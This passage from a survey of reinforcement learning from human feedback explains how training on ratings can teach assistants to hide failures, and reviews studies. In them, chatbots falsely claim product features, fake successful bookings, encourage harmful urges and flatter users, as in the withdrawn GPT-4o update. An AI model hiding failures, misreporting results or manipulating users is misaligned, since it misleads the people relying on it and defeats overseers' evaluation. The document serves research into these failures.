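In the first version of the CUDA example, a reported failure has a return of −4 and a hidden failure has a return of −5. Hiding a failure scores higher than reporting it as long as the user thinks the chance that a silent log hides a failure is below 83%. A silent log must also have a possible innocent cause, so suppose that in 4 of every 100 jobs the connection drops just after the drivers are in place, leaving a silent log and a return of 1. The assistant tries to install CUDA in the other 96 jobs and fails in 48 of them.

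| Failures hidden, out of 48 | Silent logs that hide a failure | Value of silence to a user who knows this | What scores higher after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | Hiding |
| 20 | 83% | −4 | Neither |
| 48 | 92% | −4.5 | Reporting |

If the user trusts silent logs, training teaches the assistant to hide all 48 failures. The user eventually notices that silent logs nearly always mean trouble and rates them below error messages, so training then rewards reporting failures. Once the assistant reports every failure, the only silent logs left come from dropped connections. The user learns to trust silent logs again, and training goes back to rewarding the assistant for hiding failures.

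When the user learns, the only stable point is a mixture of hiding and reporting. The assistant hides 20 of its 48 failures, the user values silence at exactly −4, and hiding and reporting score the same. The user is then calibrated, but each hidden failure still lowers their return by an extra point, so they average 3.2 per job instead of the 3.4 they would get if the assistant reported every failure.

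The cycle occurs only because dropped connections, the innocent cause of silent logs, are rare. If the connection dropped in 50 of every 100 jobs, the assistant would fail in 25 of the others, and even if it hid every failure, only a third of silent logs would hide one. A perfectly informed user would value a silent log at −1, well above an error message. The assistant would then keep hiding every failure, even if the user learned that it was doing so.

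Filan described the same circularity to Emmons. If Filan believes a robot has an 80% chance of being deceptive, it will overjustify, and if he believes the chance is 1%, it will deceive him. To be right, he has to find the narrow range of beliefs that produces a robot matching them, and he called this a hard problem. Emmons agreed that the question was interesting and said the team had not yet analysed how training could reach a good equilibrium. Their theorem describes a policy that is already optimal for RLHF.

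### Choosing what to believe

The team called one part of the problem "strategically choosing B". Emmons asked Filan to imagine a game in which the human first submits a belief map $B$, and RLHF then returns whichever policy looks best under that map. The human wants the policy with the highest true return, and the most accurate map may not produce it.

In the example above, suppose the user decides to treat every silent log as 90% likely to hide a failure. Silence is then worth −4.4, so training favours reporting, and the user gets 3.4 points per job, compared with 3.2 for the calibrated user. After training, every remaining silent log comes from a dropped connection, so the user's belief is badly wrong. But the assistant can't do anything about dropped connections, so the error doesn't affect what it learns.

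Emmons pointed out that people can be too suspicious of a robot or not suspicious enough. If they are too suspicious, the robot they train will spend its time proving that it isn't destroying their house. If they aren't suspicious enough, it might conclude that they want their house destroyed. Filan thought that someone who prefers overjustification to deception might want to be a little paranoid. He added that people rate the robot before it has finished training, so it may be rational for their beliefs not to match its exact policy.

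People can't choose what to believe, but a company could instruct its raters to score any unexplained silence as a failure. Those raters would no longer be reporting how good the outcome seemed to them, so this solution also gives up *sincere rating*. It also fails when CUDA installs only 10% of the time, because no belief about silent logs then leads RLHF to the right policy, which is to stop after installing the drivers.

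### What it takes to stay calibrated

A user who prefers accurate beliefs to useful ones needs a lot of information. Emmons and colleagues show that a user who knows how the game works can keep track of a changing AI if they also know its initial policy and update rule.

Suppose the assistant starts by reporting every failure, and each round of training moves it 10 percentage points towards whichever behaviour scores higher. A user who knows this can work out the assistant's current behaviour without checking any machines. After the first round, the assistant hides 10% of failures, so a user who sees a silent log assigns a 55% probability to a hidden failure. That probability rises to 71%, 78% and 83% over the next three rounds. In the fifth round, the assistant hides 50% of failures and the user's probability reaches 86%, which is over the threshold, so the assistant drops back to hiding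 40%. It then alternates between 40% and 50%. A user who stopped updating after the first round would keep valuing silence at about −2.3, and training would continue until the assistant hid every failure.

To know the update rule for a real language model, the user would have to predict what a neural network learns from thousands of comparisons, including their own, and nobody can do that precisely. Calibrated probabilities for the possible policies would also be enough, but the user would need a way to get them. It might be more practical to inspect the machine after a random sample of silent logs. This measures the rate of hidden failures directly, although further training can make the estimate out of date.

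In the equilibrium above, the user is calibrated, but the assistant hides 20 failures in every 100 jobs. This seems to conflict with Lang and colleagues' point that $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy, a case they call unrealistic.

The equality also holds at this equilibrium. The user values the 24 silent logs at −4 each, or −96 in total, and their true value is 4 × 1 + 20 × (−5) = −96. A learner that compared whole policies, each judged by a user who knew that policy, would score always reporting at 3.4 and the mixture at 3.2, and would choose always reporting. But RLHF learns from comparisons of individual runs, made by a user with one set of beliefs at a time. If the assistant hides one more failure while the user still trusts silence, that run gets a better score. Hiding it makes the user trust silence less, which lowers the value of all later silent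 logs, but the comparison of that run doesn't include this effect.

Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that washes dishes in a room without a camera. The person outside may have perfectly calibrated expectations about what happens in the room, so that they aren't wrong on average. The robot still has a reason to bring out a clean porcelain plate to prove it has done the work, even though it might drop the plate, because a run that ends with a visible clean plate looks better than one that doesn't.

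### Teaching with praise and blame

So far, every user except the one who chose a belief map for its results has honestly reported how good the logs seem. Raters may also choose their feedback for its effect, and for different reasons. A teacher gives whatever feedback will lead the learner to the right behaviour. Someone who games the system wants to pull the result towards their own wishes and away from what everyone's honest feedback would produce.

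Teaching appears to be very common. Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied it in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). In one of their examples, an owner wants his dog, Fido, to follow a path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds, so he gives Fido a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house. If Fido treats the biscuits as a sign that he is doing the right thing, he will learn to go inside. But if he only wants biscuits, he can earn more by walking back and forth. Going straight in along a three-step path earns three biscuits, while stepping forward and back earns one biscuit every two steps for as long as the owner keeps giving them.

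Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, meaning a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. It lets them test what people think they are doing when they give feedback. Someone who designs rewards for a reward-maximiser should avoid such cycles, for example by giving a biscuit only at the door or by punishing steps backwards. Someone who uses rewards as signals has no reason to avoid them, because they expect the learner to work out which policy $\pi^*$ they have in mind:

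$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. This learner computes how likely the teacher would be to give that feedback if $\pi^*$ were the target.

In the first set of experiments, people gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over time. In the third, they interactively trained learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward and some of which interpreted feedback as a signal. In all three, people were strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments to communicate. People who receive rewards and punishments seem to expect them to be used this way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found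 that people expect harmless punishments that convey a message to be as effective as harmful ones.

### The same step, praised or punished

Teachers also adjust their feedback to what the learner already does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

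Each participant trained one dog over three attempts and rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It behaved as described in the first two attempts and always took the roundabout route in the third. All participants therefore saw the same first step in the third attempt, and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
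|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Nothing was hidden from the participants, so they weren't guessing about what the dog had done. They seem to have judged the step by whether it was an improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as the advantage of an action over what the learner would normally do. In the software example, suppose the assistant installs the drivers and stops, for a return of 1. If it used to try CUDA without the drivers, for a return of −5, the advantage is 6. If it used to install the drivers and then CUDA, for an average return of 3.5, the advantage is −2.5. A learner that treated those two ratings as returns would infer that the user's preferences had changed.

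This model also explains why praise fades. Once the assistant reliably does the right thing, doing it again is no improvement, so the action's advantage falls to zero. Giving less praise saves the trainer effort, but it can confuse a learner that assumes feedback doesn't depend on its policy. MacGlashan and colleagues describe how a robot trained with an earlier algorithm, TAMER, can unlearn a behaviour when the trainer stops praising it.

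Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. The researchers used it to teach five behaviours to a physical robot. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve. But a trainer can't see the robot's policy and has to estimate it by watching the robot. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally with three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they prove converges for all three.

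Comparisons are less exposed to this problem than ratings. If the user judges each run against the same baseline $V$, the baseline cancels:

$$(G(s) - V) - (G(s') - V) = G(s) - G(s').$$

The user may be pleased with both runs this month and disappointed with both next month, but they will still prefer the same one. This is a good reason to ask people for comparisons while a policy is changing. If the two runs start from different situations, the user's expectations may not cancel out, because they may expect more from one run than from the other.

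### Raters who exaggerate

Most RLHF systems combine feedback from many people, who may want different things. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who choose their answers to get the policy they like best. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misrepresenting what they want, whatever the other raters do.

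One of their proofs uses a simple case with two raters, which we can illustrate with two ways of installing software. The first rater cares only about speed, and the second cares only about clear explanations. Behaviour A scores ½ on both, while behaviour B scores ¾ on speed and 0 on explanations. The method learns each rater's reward function from their comparisons and picks the behaviour with the highest total reward.

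| | Total for A | Total for B | Method picks | First rater gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | A | ½ |
| First rater pretends to dislike explanations | 0 + ½ = ½ | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | B | ¾ |

The first rater doesn't mind explanations. But by answering as though each point of explanation lowered their payoff by a point, they get the faster behaviour and reduce the second rater's payoff from ½ to 0.

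The lie would be hard to spot. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, the first rater would choose B over A in 56% of comparisons if honest and 68% if exaggerating, and a sincere person could produce either figure. The learner is designed to infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people answer, so a rater can exaggerate a preference by answering more consistently.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by claiming to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody but distinguishes the rater's favourite behaviour from everyone else's. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that can reward voters for misreporting what they want.

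A strategyproof training method would remove raters' incentive to misreport their preferences, but with $k$ raters, no such method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the highest possible average satisfaction. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem implies that if a deterministic voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Suppose there are ten voters, and that voter's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to all ten. The rule picks the favourite, for a total of 1 instead of nearly 10. The $1/k$ limit also applies to methods that choose at random.

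The paper addresses this problem by assuming that the assistant can adjust each feature independently of the others. The method estimates how much weight each rater puts on a feature and takes the median. If three raters put weights of 2, 3 and 10 on speed, and the third claims 100, the average rises from 5 to 35 but the median is still 3. The method also allows for estimation error by picking the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. It is only approximately strategyproof, because the estimates come from a limited number of comparisons. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving that gain takes about four times as many comparisons.

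These results show what a rater could gain by rating strategically, but they don't measure how many raters do it. Someone who is paid to compare answers and will never use the assistant has little to gain. An activist who rates political answers, or a company that rates reviews of its own products, has more. Raters who see everything and give enough comparisons can gain from strategic rating only if they want different things. If there is only one such rater, honest answers already lead to the policy they like best. A lone rater who can't see everything may still do better by rating strategically, as the user who chose to distrust silence did.

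### Is it safer to take people literally?

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that assuming people are teaching can be riskier for a learner than assuming they are just doing the task, even though people do teach. They compare two kinds of human and two kinds of robot. A *literal* human just does the task, while a *pedagogic* human acts to teach a robot that takes people literally. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is teaching.

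In the paper's example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. A robot that sees a pedagogic human on the pavement can therefore conclude that the grass is off limits, but the same choice by a literal human is only weak evidence of this.

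We can add some payoffs. Suppose grass is allowed half the time, and the robot can then take a short cut worth 3 points if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot thinks there is still a one in three chance that grass is allowed. The short cut is worth 3 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = ⅓ on average, so it goes ahead. A pedagogic robot is certain that grass is forbidden and stays off it. The average payoffs are:

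| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a teacher, but it does worst with someone who took the pavement for no particular reason. Milli and Dragan prove that the ranking is the same in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff, though some of the values may be equal. Let $H_0$ and $R_0$ be the literal human and robot, $H_1$ and $R_1$ the pedagogic ones, and $U$ the shared payoff. The proof compares neighbouring pairs, from the best to the worst:

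1. $U(H_1, R_1) \ge U(H_1, R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to a pedagogic human.
2. $U(H_1, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_0)$, because the pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal human would.
3. $U(H_0, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to a literal human.

Mistaking a literal human for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal human. But which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. With the payoffs above, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are teachers.

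Milli and Dragan also tested the ranking on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. The participants moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot then had to infer from a route which colours were safe.

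As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, although that difference wasn't significant. One reason may be that the pedagogic model described only 70% of the people asked to teach better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That explains only part of the result, since a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one.

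Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted teachers' routes far better than either one alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They show that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences, because a model can get better at predicting routes that already make the answer obvious while getting worse at predicting ambiguous ones, where the robot's inference depends more on the model. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of building more assumptions about teachers into them.

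### From demonstrations to ratings

The theorem covers ratings as well as demonstrations, provided the rater and the AI share a payoff. It therefore doesn't apply to raters who rate strategically because their goals differ from one another's. It also doesn't apply to an assistant that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, because such an assistant gains from hidden failures that hurt the user.

For teachers, the weak point is step 2, which assumes that teaching works at least as well on a literal learner as not teaching. This is plausible for demonstrations, because a route chosen to make a point is still a good route. It is much less plausible for praise, which a literal learner treats as reward to collect. Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments tended to give praise that would lead such a learner to repeat a loop to collect more of it. If Fido were a literal learner, his owner would do better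 to give him one biscuit at the door. If people don't adapt their praise to the learner, taking it literally may be the worse mistake.

Comparisons of complete runs are closer to demonstrations in this respect. Someone who compares a dog that went inside with a dog that paced up and down the path will prefer the first, whether they are teaching or just saying what they like, so a literal learner loses little by ignoring the difference. It does worse with the user who marks a failed CUDA installation as better to encourage a timid assistant, because it will overestimate the value of failures.

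To interpret that answer as a lesson, a learner would need information about how timid the user thinks the assistant is and how the user expects the assistant to react to the comparison. The comparison contains neither, and a user who misread the log could have given the same answer.

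## Experiments with people and language models

The theorems about passive evaluators describe what goes wrong if people follow certain formulas. To find out whether changing the model of the human matters in practice, researchers have to train AI systems with different models and compare how the systems behave.

### Rating advice before or after following it

Liang and colleagues make the most direct comparison in *RLHS*. They train chatbots on feedback given either right after a conversation or once the consequences of the advice are known, and keep the rest of the training the same.

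In their main task, a customer chooses between three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. The customer also has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Some entries in the table are unspecified, so the chatbot doesn't always know the answer. The customer's true utility is:

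- 0 if they buy nothing;
- −1 if the product doesn't meet their requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

In one of the paper's examples, television A costs $1,860 and has 8K resolution, B costs $1,010 and has no resolution specified, and C costs $1,438 and has 8K resolution. Buying C gives a utility of 1 and buying A gives 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended B and claimed that it had 8K resolution, so the simulated customer bought it. A chatbot trained on later feedback recommended C.

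A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers during training. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and said which store's service it preferred. In the later-feedback version, a simulator told the customer whether the product met their requirement before they stated a preference. The researchers call this *partial hindsight* because the customer learns only about the product they bought. The simulator's report replaces an experience that would be slow or harmful for real people.

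Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who leaves the conversation believing that it has 8K with probability $b$ expects a value of $2b - 1$, which the chatbot can raise just by making claims. If the simulator instead reports 8K with probability $w$, the average outcome is $2w - 1$, and the chatbot's claims about the television can't change $w$, even if the simulator is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulator could still do harm, because the chatbot might learn to recommend products whose value the simulator overestimates.

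The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons, using either DPO or a reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Algorithm | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
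| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would get a utility of 0, so customers did worse by following the advice of the chatbots with near-perfect ratings. Tests with restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern. Later feedback still helped when the small model being trained also acted as the simulator, with a true utility of 0.12 under PPO.

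### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the regret rate was calculated from these choices.

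| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in the last three rows were highly significant. But the first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. First ratings correlated with true utility only among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight.

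This experiment is more relevant to *no later action* than to the other two conditions, because the chatbot can influence both the first rating and the later purchase. But later feedback also gives the evaluator more information. A passive evaluator who never bought anything might have produced an equally honest chatbot if they had seen the table of features before rating the conversation. The study had no such group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from waiting for the customer's decision and how much from revealing the facts.

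Partial hindsight also leaves a loophole. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that A was the only suitable model. A customer who buys A will find that its racks adjust and may never learn that they could have saved $180. Revealing every product's features afterwards would close this loophole, but real customers rarely find out that much.

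How long should an evaluator wait? If they see $N$ further steps, and each reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then the difference they see between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 at $N = 0$, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A buyer can see a television's resolution at once, but the effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear, and a simulator would have to predict a long chain of events correctly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for complex processes with many stages.

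### More convincing but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already looked for this kind of failure in language models by testing whether people get worse at spotting a model's mistakes after it is trained with RLHF.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, but the evaluators had to judge for themselves. They had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program. Thirty-five people evaluated the answers, and ten students evaluated the programs.

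These evaluators were close to ideal passive observers. Nothing they did afterwards could change an answer. They earned more for correct judgements, so they had reason to be sincere. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, so they couldn't adjust their expectations to the model. But they lacked time, which limited them much as a partial view of the output would.

For question answering, the researchers trained one model with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

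| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. For a fair comparison, the last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The evaluators also put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it.

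After RLHF, the models invented more plausible evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex structure, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote.

### Problems with the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the question-answering model had received only the beginning of each passage during RLHF. In their analysis, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could only reward how good an argument sounded.

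Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the question-answering model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the question-answering model to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to shortened passages for the question-answering model and no passage for the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It had fallen in their reproduction of the original training, so the missing text alone doesn't explain that fall.

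The programming set-up had a milder version of the issue. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could be at most 384 tokens long. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. They didn't retrain the programming model or the other question-answering model, or repeat the study with people.

Even given their criticism, the human results show that training can produce a model that misleads real evaluators, because people who had the whole passage approved more wrong answers after RLHF. But the training was unusual, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was an intended part of the design, although the original paper doesn't mention it. Even if it was, the experiment is about evaluators who can see almost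 nothing relevant, the kind for whom Lang and colleagues' theory predicts the most trouble.

### Telling users what they want to hear

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model can learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users have often just told the model a good deal about themselves, whereas paid raters usually judge somebody else's conversation and the model has no information about them.

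They simulated users with language models and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to users, collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual replies marked as good or bad. There were four kinds of conversation:

- Users looking for emotional support described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage it.
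- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of making it.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to make them more likely to do it, because the simulated users enjoyed the experience and then gave better ratings.
- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views.

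The booking task resembles the software example, but the assistant can also lie in words. The advice task also drops the *no later action* assumption, because what the user does next affects their rating. In all four tasks, however, the simulated users followed the same rating instructions throughout training. A real customer who arrived at the airport without a ticket would probably trust the next confirmation less, so the experiment assumes a *fixed belief map* that real users may not have.

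In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to give it to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose those 2% give a thumbs-up only to harmful replies and the other 98% only to good ones. A model that always gives good replies gets a thumbs-up 98% of the time, one that always gives harmful replies gets one 2% of the time, and one that gives each group the replies it rewards gets one every time. A developer who watched only the average rating would see a gain of two percentage points over the harmless model and no sign of the harm.

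Two possible remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even at 75% of the data, but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, it stopped the lies about successful bookings and left the model steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

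Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. All their users were simulated, and they describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. They argue that if even a small minority of real users rate this way, a model could learn to find them. The experiment supports the claim that a model could learn to find such users, but only data about real users could support the claim that such a minority exists.

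### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The post says that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

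The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed, and its account doesn't separate their effects. The ratings were therefore probably part of the cause, but we don't know how large a part.

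OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Collecting more immediate ratings is a poor way to discover that a model has learned to please users at the moment they rate it.

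In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a step towards *RLHS*, though people can stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that keeps telling them they are right.

This case involved real users who could act on what ChatGPT told them, so *no later action* clearly did not hold. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI published no measurements of what users did or how their lives went afterwards. The flattery also didn't depend on hiding anything from users, who could read all of it. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the earlier evidence about paid raters, accept that training on user feedback has given production systems an incentive to mislead people.

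### An assistant that helps someone build

In an assistance game, the human acts alongside the assistant instead of rating it. Laidlaw and colleagues used this approach in *AssistanceZero* to train an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see a plan of the finished house, but both the human and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them. A correct placement or removal earns the pair 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant knows only that a block has a 40% chance of being correct, placing it would lose 0.2 points on average, while at 60% it would gain 0.2. The assistant therefore has a reason to watch the human until it knows enough to help. It can do some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, with little knowledge of the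 plan, but it needs to know much more to add decorations. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work on assistance games.

The researchers first tried PPO, which failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and cost points, so it learned to do very little. AssistanceZero separates working out what the human wants from deciding how to help:

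1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of actions and estimate their rewards.
3. The assistant takes an action that the search favours.
4. After each batch of games, training compares the network's predictions with the true plans and the human's actual moves, and teaches the network to choose as the search did.

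In tests with a simulated builder, the PPO assistants built at most 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. AssistanceZero did just as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the tests.

### Finding a model of the builder

This method requires training with a simulated human, and the choice of simulation matters. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people, then compared several models with the recordings. The table shows four of these models. A lower prediction error means the model assigned higher probability to what the real players did when building alone.

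| Model of the human | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximately Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero (reinforcement learning with search) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational builder, which follows the same basic idea as the usual model of human comparisons, was the worst predictor and worked much faster than people did. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes built up and it finished too little of the house. The researchers chose the combination of imitation and planning. These results are a reason for caution about using the Boltzmann formula to model a human who acts, but they don't show that it is equally bad at predicting which of two clips someone prefers,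 since building a house takes hundreds of connected decisions.

They used that simulated builder to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One predicted what the builder would do next, much like a code-completion tool, and acted when it was confident. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
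|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

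AssistanceZero shows that developers can train a useful assistant for a human who keeps acting. It doesn't show that this works better than RLHF, because the study didn't include an assistant trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually assumes a single agent and that evaluators would struggle to judge isolated actions, for example whether the assistant should have moved left or up.

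The game also leaves out the problem that Emmons and colleagues study, because builder and assistant can both see every block, so the assistant can't hide a mistake. The training program had the plan of every house, so it could score each action correctly without human ratings. RLHF exists because people often can't write down what they want as a plan that a program can score actions against.

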